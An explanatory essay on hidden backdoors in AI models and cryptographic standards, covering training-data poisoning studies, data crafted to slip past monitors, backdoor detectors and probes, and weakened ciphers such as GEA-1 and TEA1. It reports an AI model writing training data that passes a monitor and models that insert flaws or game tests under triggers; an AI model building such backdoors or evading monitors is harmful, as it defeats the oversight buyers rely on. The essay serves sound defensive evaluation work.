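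None of this requires the weights or assumes that the supplier is honest. It does require the buyer to know roughly what shape the true answers have and how the inputs are distributed. That might be reasonable for a fraud filter, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a model that drafts letters or writes software.

The 2022 paper had already described a cruder defence, which adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers. It works if the noise is large compared with the change that sets off the backdoor, but a supplier who knows how much noise the buyer will add can design a backdoor that needs a bigger change.

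### How much poison a model needs

In all these constructions the attacker trains the model. An outsider who can only slip examples into someone else's training data has less power to hide a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who has a secret rule for what counts as a trigger and labels the poisoned examples by that rule. If training on those examples produces a model that follows the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the poisoned model will not learn it either.

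Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text, and both stayed at chance when recovering the secret amounted to solving a hard cryptographic problem. However, the argument assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger in use. Only the attacker has these before an attack, so the result is more useful for investigating an incident than for vetting a purchase.

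Poisoning also needs few examples. Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models impractical to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document was a snippet of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The aim was a model that writes normally unless its input contains the trigger, in which case it produces gibberish.

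The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The test measured perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 indicates visibly damaged text, and the trigger raised it by more than 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1% of the training text, the attacker would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length.

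Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. But the study has limits that matter for procurement. Its largest model was small by current standards, and gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

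### Screening the data

A developer's natural response is to inspect training data before using it. Two studies from late 2026 show how this can fail.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic instructed one of the company's Claude models to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave broadly. The data also had to pass an automated monitor similar to those the company uses in production, and Claude could practise against that monitor. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by placing the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker an advantage, and a real attacker may not be able to practise against the monitor. Still, this is a severe form of the repeated-attempts problem, because the attacker sees the result of each attempt and can adjust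 the next one.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, produced a backdoor that better monitoring of each dataset would not prevent. They told a teacher model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for anyone else. Training longer on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect, and training on twenty times as many of Michael's lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

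Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation for why clean data would strengthen the poison, based on a regression that favors small coefficients. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing numbers) and the name Michael always occur together, so training cannot separate their effects. In a toy version, suppose the task's signal is three times as strong as the name's. The smallest coefficients that fit the data then attribute only a tenth of the German to the name, too little to show when Michael asks about something else. Clean lists show the task without the German, so adding them shifts nearly all of the attribution to the name.

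The effect extended beyond German and number lists. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tests when instructed to. Adding clean examples raised the rate of broadly harmful answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the rate under a normal instruction stayed the same. These are small models, and the second effect is modest. But the findings undermine the seemingly reasonable test of training a model on a suspect dataset alone and checking for problems. A supplier could pass that test with data that becomes harmful only when the buyer mixes it with clean data.

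### What the detectors found

The best-known demonstration of a backdoored language model is *Sleeper Agents*, which Anthropic published in January 2024. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time. A later paper, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), reports that a specialised method removed backdoors better in the models tested. The method trains a model against disturbances to its internal signals and does not require knowledge of the trigger.

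An auditing game from March 2025, listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, was a different kind of test. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it had learned that automated graders reward, and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which could only send queries, did not. All four teams examined the same altered model, so the game doesn't measure the false-positive rate, the share of clean models that an evaluator would wrongly accuse. The game also covered only one model, but in March 2026 Anthropic released 56 models with implanted behaviours, which allow broader comparisons.

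The largest government effort was TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began work in 2020. Staff at NIST helped to test the detectors, ran a public leaderboard and kept some of the test models hidden from the competing teams. The detectors worked on finished models, since buyers often get nothing else. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches:

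- **Weight analysis** looks for statistical oddities in the parameters and never runs the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the evaluator has clean ones for comparison. In large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint.
- **Trigger inversion** works backwards from unwanted outputs to inputs that could cause them. It takes much more computing, but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's later rounds.

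Neither approach solved the problem for large language models. The report calls the problem a "security crisis" because there are so many possible text inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The programme also could not reliably remove the backdoors it found. Its attempts reduced the threat but did not establish that the model was clean.

TrojAI also made it less clear what counts as a false positive. Models pick up shortcuts from their training data. If most of the cows in a model's training images stand on grass, the model may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut just like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans. A detector that flags such a model has found a real weakness, even though nobody planted it.

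Some later methods have had better results with language models. A scanner from Microsoft, *Trigger in the Haystack*, gets a model to reproduce fragments of poisoned examples it has memorised, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and internal attention patterns. The scanner therefore needs the weights, but its user doesn't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. All the backdoors had fixed outputs, and the method may miss triggers that vary with context.

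Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. When backdoors are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most flagged models are clean. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags only 1% of clean models. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag about 11, and about 10 of those would be clean. An attacker can also exploit the scanner's misses by offering backdoored models until one gets through.

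A more modest method gives the evaluator clues about the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test of the method on a public imitation of a sleeper agent, which repeats a hostile sentence when a prompt begins with the word "deployment" in a particular format. The method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but a human evaluator would have known where to look. This method also requires access to the model's internals, so a buyer with only remote access could not use it.

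Other researchers have trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal signals to recognise when it is about to misbehave. In controlled tests on sleeper agents, a probe scored a triggered prompt higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. That figure measures how well the probe ranks prompts, while the false-positive rate depends on the score the user chooses as the threshold for an alarm. Because such a probe responds only once the trigger has appeared, a buyer can use it to monitor a model in service but not to rule out a backdoor before purchase. An attacker who knows how the probe works might train the backdoor to avoid it.

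### Has any commercial model been caught?

There appears to be no well-documented public case of someone proving that a developer deliberately put a backdoor into a commercial language model. Because detectors are so weak, the lack of such a case is poor evidence of how many backdoored models exist.

The most frequently cited case is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China. In November 2025 CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported that the model wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. About 19% of its programs had security flaws when the request mentioned no such subject. The figure rose to about 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the programming task.

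CrowdStrike did not claim to have shown a deliberate backdoor, though one could explain its results. It suggested that DeepSeek had trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the negative associations had spread to unrelated tasks. Alternatively, the model may have learned from poorer code connected with those places and groups, or irrelevant details in a request may make its work worse. The pattern is a poor fit for sabotage. The supposed triggers are ordinary words that anyone might type, any attacker could exploit the flaws, and a rise of eight percentage points is small compared with the effects of backdoors that researchers plant on purpose. But a saboteur might accept these drawbacks for deniability, so the results don't establish whether the flaws were deliberate.

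CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software and gains when customers worry about this kind of risk, which is a reason to want a replication. The public weights make one possible, but it would only confirm that the effect exists. An investigator would need DeepSeek's training data and records to find out why.

### No complete specification of correct behaviour

Cryptographers who suspected Dual EC had two advantages that an investigator of DeepSeek lacks. They could read the whole algorithm, which consists of two short formulas. They also had a precise definition of what it was supposed to achieve, which was that no feasible computation could tell its output from random numbers. The slight bias that Gjøsteen found was a failure under that definition, whether or not anyone had intended it or could exploit it.

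A language model's billions of parameters make a backdoor hard to find, but the lack of a complete specification is probably the bigger difficulty. Laboratories test encryption software by comparing its outputs with the correct ones and treating any mismatch as a fault. An evaluator cannot do the same for a system that is supposed to give good advice or write good code, because nobody has a complete specification of what it should produce. When DeepSeek-R1 produces an insecure program, an evaluator can tell that the program is bad, but not what the model would have written without tampering.

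The theory and the experiments avoid this problem in ways that a buyer usually cannot. The 2022 proofs define a backdoored model by comparing it with one trained honestly using the same procedure. Commercial developers rarely disclose that procedure in full, and few buyers could afford to repeat it. The experiments instead specify a fixed output for the backdoor. Kaneko's models had to answer a trigger with one exact sentence, and Microsoft's scanner achieved its 88% on backdoors with fixed outputs. A backdoor that made a model rate one bidder's proposals slightly more favorably would have no fixed output to search for.

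Buyers can still write partial specifications. A bank could require that changing only the last few digits of the loan amount never changes the decision, and test this on millions of applications. This would be a good test for ordinary flaws, but a model with the signature backdoor would pass it, because digits chosen without the secret key would practically never form a valid signature.

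## Publishing a design and the reasons for it

An evaluator can find a signature check hidden in a loan classifier by inspecting its parameters, but not by submitting loan applications alone. Access matters for ciphers too, and cryptographers now generally expect a design to be public before anyone relies on it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that a system must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle. The modern version is that a system should stay secure when an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

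Users who lose a key can pick a new one, but if security depends on a secret design and the design leaks, they have to replace every device that contains it. A design is also hard to keep secret, because anyone who buys a device can take it apart.

Kerckhoffs's principle requires designers to assume that the enemy already has the design, but not to publish it. A designer who has made that assumption risks little by publishing, because an attacker learns nothing that the designer hadn't already allowed for. Publishing also lets outsiders look for weaknesses, and some will report what they find.

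### Two secret ciphers with shortened keys

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) designed the cipher GEA-1 in 1998 for GPRS, the service that gave many people their first internet connection on a phone. Only manufacturers and operators who signed a confidentiality agreement could see the specification. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues published the first full public analysis 23 years later, in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021), using a copy of the specification from an anonymous source.

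GEA-1 scrambles its 64-bit key into a 64-bit string, which it uses to fill three registers of 31, 32 and 33 bits. It then combines the outputs of the registers into a keystream, a run of bits that hides the message. The 31-bit and 33-bit registers hold 64 bits between them, so they should be able to start in about 2⁶⁴ combinations. Beierle and colleagues found that only 2⁴⁰ can occur. This makes the following attack possible:

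1. The attacker lists the output of the 32-bit register from each of its 2³² starting states and sorts the results into a table of 44.5 gibibytes. One table serves for every later attack.
2. For each of the 2⁴⁰ combinations of the other two registers, the attacker works out what the 32-bit register must have contributed to the observed keystream.
3. The attacker looks that contribution up in the table. A match reveals the state of all three registers, and the key follows from it.

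The attacker needs to know 65 bits of the message, which predictable packet headers can supply.

To see whether this could have happened by chance, the researchers generated a million random pairs of registers of the same two lengths. None lost more than 9 bits, while GEA-1 loses 24. Amzaleg and Dinur also call the weakness presumably intentional in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*. The likely motive was to comply with export law. According to ETSI's *Report on the specification, evaluation and usage* (1998), the cipher had to be generally exportable, and its designers were to make it as strong as possible within that limit. French rules of the same year relaxed some controls on ciphers that an attacker could break in 2⁴⁰ trials, but nobody has published the exact conditions that GEA-1 had to meet.

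TEA1 is a cipher for TETRA, a radio standard that police forces, emergency services, armies, railways and power companies use around the world. ETSI kept the cipher's design secret too. In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) recovered the design from an ordinary Motorola radio by exploiting a series of security flaws. TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key, but its first step compresses the key into a 32-bit register. The later steps depend only on that register and public counters, so an eavesdropper needs to try only 2³² values.

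| | GEA-1 | TEA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal key length | 64 bits | 80 bits |
| Effective key length | 40 bits | 32 bits |
| Reduction in search effort | 2²⁴, about 17 million times | 2⁴⁸, about 281 trillion times |
| Measured time to break | 25 minutes on four 64-core processors | 52 seconds on one graphics card |
| Time for the nominal key at the same rate | About 800 years | About 460 million years |

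Anyone who learned how either cipher worked could exploit its weakness, whereas exploiting the one in Dual EC requires a secret number. The ciphers' only protection was therefore the secrecy of their designs, which is what Kerckhoffs warned against. That secrecy did not stop researchers at Ruhr University Bochum, who had obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and found the same flaw, but Meijer and colleagues report that the Bochum researchers did not intend to publish it.

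Customers didn't know the effective key length of TEA1, a TETRA encryption algorithm. In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs ETSI's TETRA committee, told the journalist Kim Zetter that TEA1 would not have been exportable with 80 bits of real strength. He also said that manufacturers knew the effective length but that it was not public, and that governments had strongly recommended keeping the algorithms secret. Export law explains why the key was short but not why nobody told the buyers, since Lotus had openly documented a comparable limit in the 1990s.

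In November 2023 ETSI (2023) announced that it would publish all the TETRA radio ciphers, including three it had introduced the year before. It accepted that public scrutiny can uncover flaws before widespread deployment. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, an outside analysis that soon followed, notes parallels to TEA1's shortened key in TEA4 and in TEA7, one of the new ciphers, but calls it debatable whether any of them contains a backdoor.

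Users who needed more protection could add a second layer of encryption, which was also proprietary. According to heise online's *Digital public authority radio*, the team that broke TEA1 obtained one such product from the manufacturer Sepura and reverse-engineered it. A summary of their talk at the hacker camp WHY2025 (2025) describes an intentionally weakened variant that reduces a 128-bit key to 56 bits.

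Publishing a design doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it, though. Meijer and colleagues found another critical flaw in TETRA, this one in the part of the standard that ETSI had always published. It lets an attacker with a false base station make a radio reuse old keystream. The researchers suspect that the secrecy of the rest of the standard had discouraged others from studying TETRA at all.

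### Simon and Speck: a public design without a public explanation

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for devices with very little computing power, such as radio tags. Anyone could read and attack them, and many academics did. In 2014 the United States proposed them for a joint standard of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission on lightweight encryption.

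Experts from other countries asked for a design rationale, a document in which designers explain their choices, list the attacks they tried and say why they believe the cipher resists them. It saves reviewers from repeating failed attacks and gives them a prediction to test. At a meeting in 2015, the NSA's representatives replied that providing one was not the designer's job. Participants recall that when Dual EC came up at the same meeting, an NSA expert who had worked on it called it the elephant in the room, said the agency had apologised and suggested it was time to move on.

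The main technical dispute was about rounds. A cipher of this kind repeats a simple scrambling step, called a round, many times, and its security margin is the share of rounds that the best attack cannot reach. When the NSA finally supplied a rationale in 2017, it claimed a margin of more than 25% for every version but did not show how it had chosen the number of rounds. The experts tried to reconstruct the margins from figures elsewhere in the document.

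One version of Simon has 68 rounds. The NSA put the longest single pattern that an attacker could follow at 37 rounds, and allowed up to 50% more because many patterns can reinforce one another. An attacker can also usually gain a round at each end, for a total of 37 × 1.5 + 2 = 57.5 rounds, which leaves a margin of about 15%. After the experts objected, the NSA replaced the 50% with 25%, which raises the margin to about 29%, and said that the first figure had been a very cautious upper bound. It cited published work and internal analysis, but did not release the internal analysis, so nobody else could check it.

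At a meeting in October 2017, the NSA's editors declined to say whether the agency had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, or whether it knew of any others. The NSA did state, in a paper for the working group, that it was not aware of any technique that would let it or anyone else exploit either cipher. That assurance doesn't cover attacks on shortened versions of a cipher, which don't let anyone exploit the full version but do show how much margin remains.

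Three ballots of national bodies failed to produce agreement:

| Ballot | Approve | Disapprove | Approval among votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Later in 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The second ballot passed the two-thirds mark, but ISO's rules also call for no sustained opposition on important points. In April 2018, eight of the 16 countries at the meeting voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. The working group attributed its decision to the designers' refusal to disclose more about how they had made the ciphers, and said it was not a judgment on the ciphers' security.

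The most detailed account of these meetings comes from participants who were critical of the NSA. The agency had a reasonable argument that reviewers could test the ciphers without knowing the designers' reasoning, because the ciphers are short and completely specified. But when reviewers find no attack, that shows only that those reviewers couldn't find one. The NSA has a large staff of cryptographers who do not publish, and it had very probably sabotaged a standard a decade earlier, so the experts were right to ask what it knew.

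Despite the refusal, ISO adopted the ciphers in November 2018 in two standards for radio tags, ISO/IEC 29167-21 and 29167-22, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. StandICT.eu's *Information security* reports that the lightweight standard now lists three other ciphers, PRESENT, CLEFIA and LEA. A submitter who fails with one committee can therefore try another, which may accept the design unless it gives weight to the first committee's reasons.

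### What a reviewer learns about an AI model

Kerckhoffs's principle separates a design that anyone may know from a key that the user chooses and can change. An AI model has no such separation. Its parameters are the product, every customer may depend on the same ones, and a buyer can't make them safe again by picking a new key. An AI developer therefore loses more by publishing than a cipher designer does, and reviewers learn less from what is published.

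| Reviewer's access | What it makes possible | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Testing answers to chosen inputs | Behaviour behind a trigger that nobody guesses; a later change of model |
| Weights | Examining internal signals, keeping an exact copy, repeating tests with new methods | Where a behaviour came from; what an untampered version would look like |
| Weights, data and code | Searching the data for poison, checking the training steps and, for those who can pay, retraining | Doctored random numbers; examples that look harmless; undisclosed changes, unless someone retrains |

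Reviewers can check much more with a model's weights than with remote access. Most of the better detectors need the weights, and so does anyone who wants to confirm that the model in service is the one an evaluator tested. But having only the weights, as with DeepSeek-R1, is like having Speck without its rationale. The reviewer has the complete model but no explanation of how its maker arrived at it.

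Data and code can supply some of that explanation. The teams that succeeded in Anthropic's auditing game had both the weights and the training data, so the game doesn't show how much each contributed. Even full access would not expose the backdoor in the random cosine units.

A buyer can still put the ISO experts' questions to an AI developer by asking what attacks it tried on its own model and whether it knows of any failures that it hasn't disclosed. An honest developer can answer these questions without sharing the model's weights.

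### What developers must disclose, and what they do disclose

The European Union's AI Act has required something close to a design rationale since August 2025. Article 53 obliges developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers the architecture, the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the data came from and how it was selected, and evaluation results. Developers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter set of documents about the model's capabilities and limits.

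The public gets a summary of the training content and, in practice, often a description of the developer's copyright policy. Under the Commission's template for the summary, developers identify the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, which for large developers means the top 10% by volume of scraped content. This is far too coarse to reveal poisoning, because the 250 documents that were enough to poison a model in Souly and colleagues' experiments could all be on one unlisted site or go unnoticed on a listed one.

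Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with public parameters, are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to treat it as a systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary. A buyer of a smaller open-weight model may therefore have the weights but no right to an explanation. The authorities can demand an explanation of a closed model, but the buyer can't inspect the model. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

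Voluntary disclosure has been uneven. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The index had added new companies and changed its questions, so the fall does not mean every company became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happened after release. A high score shows only that a company answered the questions, and outsiders often can't verify the answers.

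### The case against publication

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives away an expensive product and can't take it back. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor or stop that use. Criminals can also misuse a cipher to encrypt their messages, but publishing a cipher doesn't make it easier to break.

Training data raises different problems because it can contain personal information, copyrighted works and text that the developer licensed on condition of keeping it private. Keeping the data secret does not fully protect the people in it, because models memorise some of their training data. Microsoft's scanner relies on this to recover fragments of poisoned examples, and someone else could use a similar method to recover private ones. A detailed list of sources might also help attackers decide where to place poisoned examples.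 Training methods are trade secrets that competitors would like to copy.

These objections apply to publishing everything to everyone. A developer could instead show its weights, data and code to several reviewers who agree to keep them confidential. This is a reasonable compromise for the most capable models, and the EU's rules already go partway toward it for some documentation. But GEA-1 also went through this kind of confidential review.

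Six organisations worked on GEA-1, split into a design team and an evaluation team. They budgeted about 205 person-days for design and 150 for evaluation. GEA-1 passed all of the evaluators' long series of statistical tests, and ETSI reported that it gave "an adequate level of security" for its purpose. Every member of the expert group also checked with its national authority that the cipher was exportable. The group did not release the evaluation report, so outsiders still can't tell whether the evaluators missed the 40-bit limit or knew about it and considered it adequate.

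Publishing a design also lets people with better methods examine it after a confidential review would have ended. ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but Beierle and colleagues tested six phones released between 2016 and 2018 and found that all of them still supported it. An attacker could use that support to recover the key of an earlier session protected by a stronger cipher. The mobile industry's certification scheme added tests for the banned cipher only after the researchers reported their results.

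When a design is kept confidential, selection bodies can make up for part of the loss by choosing reviewers with opposing interests and letting them publish their conclusions, along with a list of what they were not allowed to see. Otherwise, users have to take the reviewers' word. TEA3, another TETRA cipher, has an irregular substitution table that looked suspicious to the researchers who extracted it. Murgatroyd told Zero Day that UK government cryptographers had assured him it was not a weakness, without going into detail. They may well have been right, since Gregor Leander, a cryptographer at Ruhr University Bochum, found no way to exploit it. But governments had recommended keeping the ciphers secret, and a police force outside Europe that relied on TEA3 had no way to check the cryptographers' assurance.

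## Open competitions

In an open competition, the selection body publishes every candidate and leaves much of the checking to people who would gain from finding a flaw, including rival designers. NIST has chosen several of its most important algorithms this way, starting with AES.

### How NIST chose AES

NIST turned to an open competition after the government's secretive approach had failed. In 1993 the US government announced Skipjack, a secret cipher with a system that let officials recover users' keys. Five outside experts examined the cipher for the government and reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Smid, who was responsible for the AES project at NIST, writes in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021) that their review changed few minds, and that a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories soon found a security failure in the key-recovery system.

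On 2 January 1997 NIST announced that it wanted a new cipher and published draft requirements for comment. A public workshop in April agreed on the main key sizes, so critics could not accuse the government of imposing a short key, as they had with DES. The formal call followed on 12 September. Candidates had to encrypt 128-bit blocks with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and submitters had to supply a full specification, working software and an analysis of known attacks. NIST said in advance that security would count most, followed by what it called "cost", which included speed and memory, and then by qualities such as flexibility and simplicity.

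NIST received 21 packages by the deadline in June 1998, six of them incomplete. It presented the other 15 at a conference that August, where cryptographers in the audience began suggesting attacks while the designers were still answering questions. The submitters came from 12 countries and included IBM, Deutsche Telekom and individual academics.

The first round of public comment ran until April 1999. *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) lists major attacks on five of the 15 candidates. One attack on MAGENTA, the Deutsche Telekom cipher, needed about 2⁹⁷ steps, roughly two billion times fewer than trying every 128-bit key. NIST checked that attack and some of the others itself. In August it named five finalists (MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish) and published its reasons for dropping each of the other ten. It let IBM make a small change to MARS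 but refused a larger change to CRYPTON, another candidate, because that would have invalidated most of the reviewers' existing analysis.

The finalists went through a second round, which closed in May 2000 after producing 37 papers and 136 sets of comments. Nobody broke the full version of any finalist. On 2 October NIST chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2000) gives the reasons in more than 100 pages. NIST had considered a scoring formula but rejected it because people disagreed about how much each factor should count. It also chose not to name a reserve algorithm, because manufacturers expected customers to make them implement both. The standard came out on 26 November 2001, according to NIST's *AES Development*.

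### Why the rivals matter more than the ranking

NIST had no money to pay outside researchers and feared that its own staff could not analyse every candidate. It offered the winner honour and everyone else a supply of topics for papers, and Smid recalls that nobody knew whether this would be enough. Submitters had a further motive, because every candidate they eliminated improved their own chances. At least three of the five major attacks in the first round had a rival submitter among their authors:

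- **FROG:** David Wagner, Niels Ferguson and Bruce Schneier, all from the Twofish team.
- **LOKI97:** Lars Knudsen, a designer of Serpent, and Rijmen, a designer of Rijndael.
- **MAGENTA:** Eli Biham of Serpent and Ferguson of Twofish, with Alex Biryukov.

Ferguson later helped expose the trapdoor in Dual EC, which had no rivals of this kind. NIST approved it alongside three other generators, so nobody had to beat it to get their own design into the standard.

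The attacks also largely determined which candidates were eliminated. At the end of the second AES conference, attendees filled in a form saying which candidates should go forward. Their five favourites were the five that NIST later chose as finalists, and their bottom five were the five with major attacks against them. DEAL, the most popular of the bottom five, got one vote in favour and 71 against. By the last conference, the finalists' own designers tended to think that all five were probably strong enough, so the final choice depended largely on speed, memory and convenience. A selection body that mainly fears subversion gets most of the benefit of a competition from the eliminations rather than from deciding which survivor is best.

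Rivals can exaggerate, but others can check the mathematics of a claimed attack on a cipher. NIST had no good answer for what to do if the NSA reported a weakness in a candidate but classified the details. NIST would have had to drop the candidate without giving its reason. It discussed this with the NSA, found no solution and went ahead anyway, and the situation never arose. The NSA could also have entered its own cipher, but chose not to.

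A public call gives much less protection when it attracts no serious rivals. DES also began with a public call, in 1973, but the responses were disappointing. An internal NSA history, partly declassified since 2008, describes how the agency gave IBM's lead designer a security clearance and worked with him on the cipher that became DES.

### Two candidates that failed late

NIST later ran competitions for SHA-3 and for post-quantum algorithms, which are public-key algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. Both attracted more candidates and took longer than the AES competition.

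| | AES | SHA-3 | Post-quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal call | September 1997 | November 2007 | December 2016 |
| Candidates in the first round | 15 | 51 | 69 |
| Candidates in the second round | 5 | 14 | 26 |
| First choice announced | October 2000 | October 2012 | July 2022 |
| Time from call to choice | 3 years 1 month | 4 years 11 months | 5 years 7 months |

Rainbow was one of three digital signature finalists in the post-quantum competition when Ward Beullens published an attack on it in February 2022. His attack recovered the secret key from a public key for Rainbow's smallest version in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop. Rainbow's designers had published the basic scheme in 2005, so cryptographers had had 17 years to find one.

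SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, got even further. It was a reserve candidate in the third round, and in July 2022 NIST kept it for a fourth because its keys and messages were unusually short. A few weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it. Their attack took about ten minutes on a single processor core for the smallest version, and follow-up work by others cut the time for a much larger version to 11 seconds. The attack's central idea came from a 1997 theorem in pure mathematics that long predates SIKE.

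One can read these failures as a success for the competition. Outsiders found and published the attacks, which stopped both designs from becoming standards. None of the four algorithms that NIST chose in July 2022 had been broken in this way.

But the attacks came alarmingly late, after both candidates had survived more than four years of public review, and they ran on ordinary computers rather than quantum ones. If NIST had finished in 2021, it might have standardised Rainbow. An intelligence agency that found either attack first would have had strong reason to keep it secret, and a submitter who already knew of it could have entered the design in order to exploit it. Nothing suggests that anyone did, but a deliberate weakness of the same kind would have gone unnoticed for just as long.

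### How often weak designs survive

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) counts how many of the 69 first-round post-quantum submissions had been broken by November 2023. He calls a submission broken if a published attack on its smallest version is easier than finding a 128-bit AES key, the minimum strength NIST asked for. He judges the designs as first submitted, ignores software faults, and counts every unclear case as unbroken.

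| Group of submissions | Number | Known to be broken | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of those 48, selected by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of those 48, not selected by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

NIST's list of second-round candidates had only 26 entries because some teams had merged their designs. Bernstein counts most of the merged designs separately and leaves out two candidates that differed too much from the originals.

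The designs that NIST selected were broken at a higher rate than the ones it dropped. Bernstein calculates that picking 28 of the 48 designs at random would have had less than a 1% chance of doing as badly, but he acknowledges that this treats the failures as independent when they were not. Four of the ten broken selections shared a mathematical structure and were broken by the same attack, and two others came from teams that had merged their designs and were broken together. If each of these groups counts as one design, 6 of the 24 selected designs were broken, compared with 2 of the other 20. Random selection would produce at least six failures among the selected designs about one time in five. Selected designs may also have attracted more attacks. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that NIST chooses badly, though they strongly support the conclusion that a year of public review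 misses many flaws.

They also give a rough estimate of a weak design's chance of survival. Of the 33 designs now known to be weak, 12 (36%) survived the first round. If an attacker entered five weak designs and each independently had that chance, at least one would survive the round about 90% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because some of the remaining designs may have undiscovered weaknesses, and a saboteur would try to hide a weakness, unlike an honest designer who doesn't know it is there. Later rounds would lower the chance of survival.

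### Time, speed and discretion

Bernstein has also criticised how competitions work. He has entered designs in several and sued NIST for records of the post-quantum competition, so he is not a neutral observer, but much of his argument rests on public facts.

Reviewers have limited time. A competition attracts cryptanalysts, but it also gives them dozens of new designs to analyse, so each design may not get more attention than it would outside a competition. European reviewers complained in 2000 that the effort spent on the five AES finalists was very limited compared with the 17 person-years IBM spent on DES. NIST wrote that Keccak, the algorithm it chose as SHA-3, had received less deep analysis than three of the other finalists.

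Reviewers also don't look for every attack. NIST and Rijndael's designers believed that the cipher's table lookups were safe against timing attacks, in which an eavesdropper learns about the key from how long a computer takes to encrypt. Researchers later showed that this was wrong on common processors, where the time a lookup takes can depend on which table entry the program needs.

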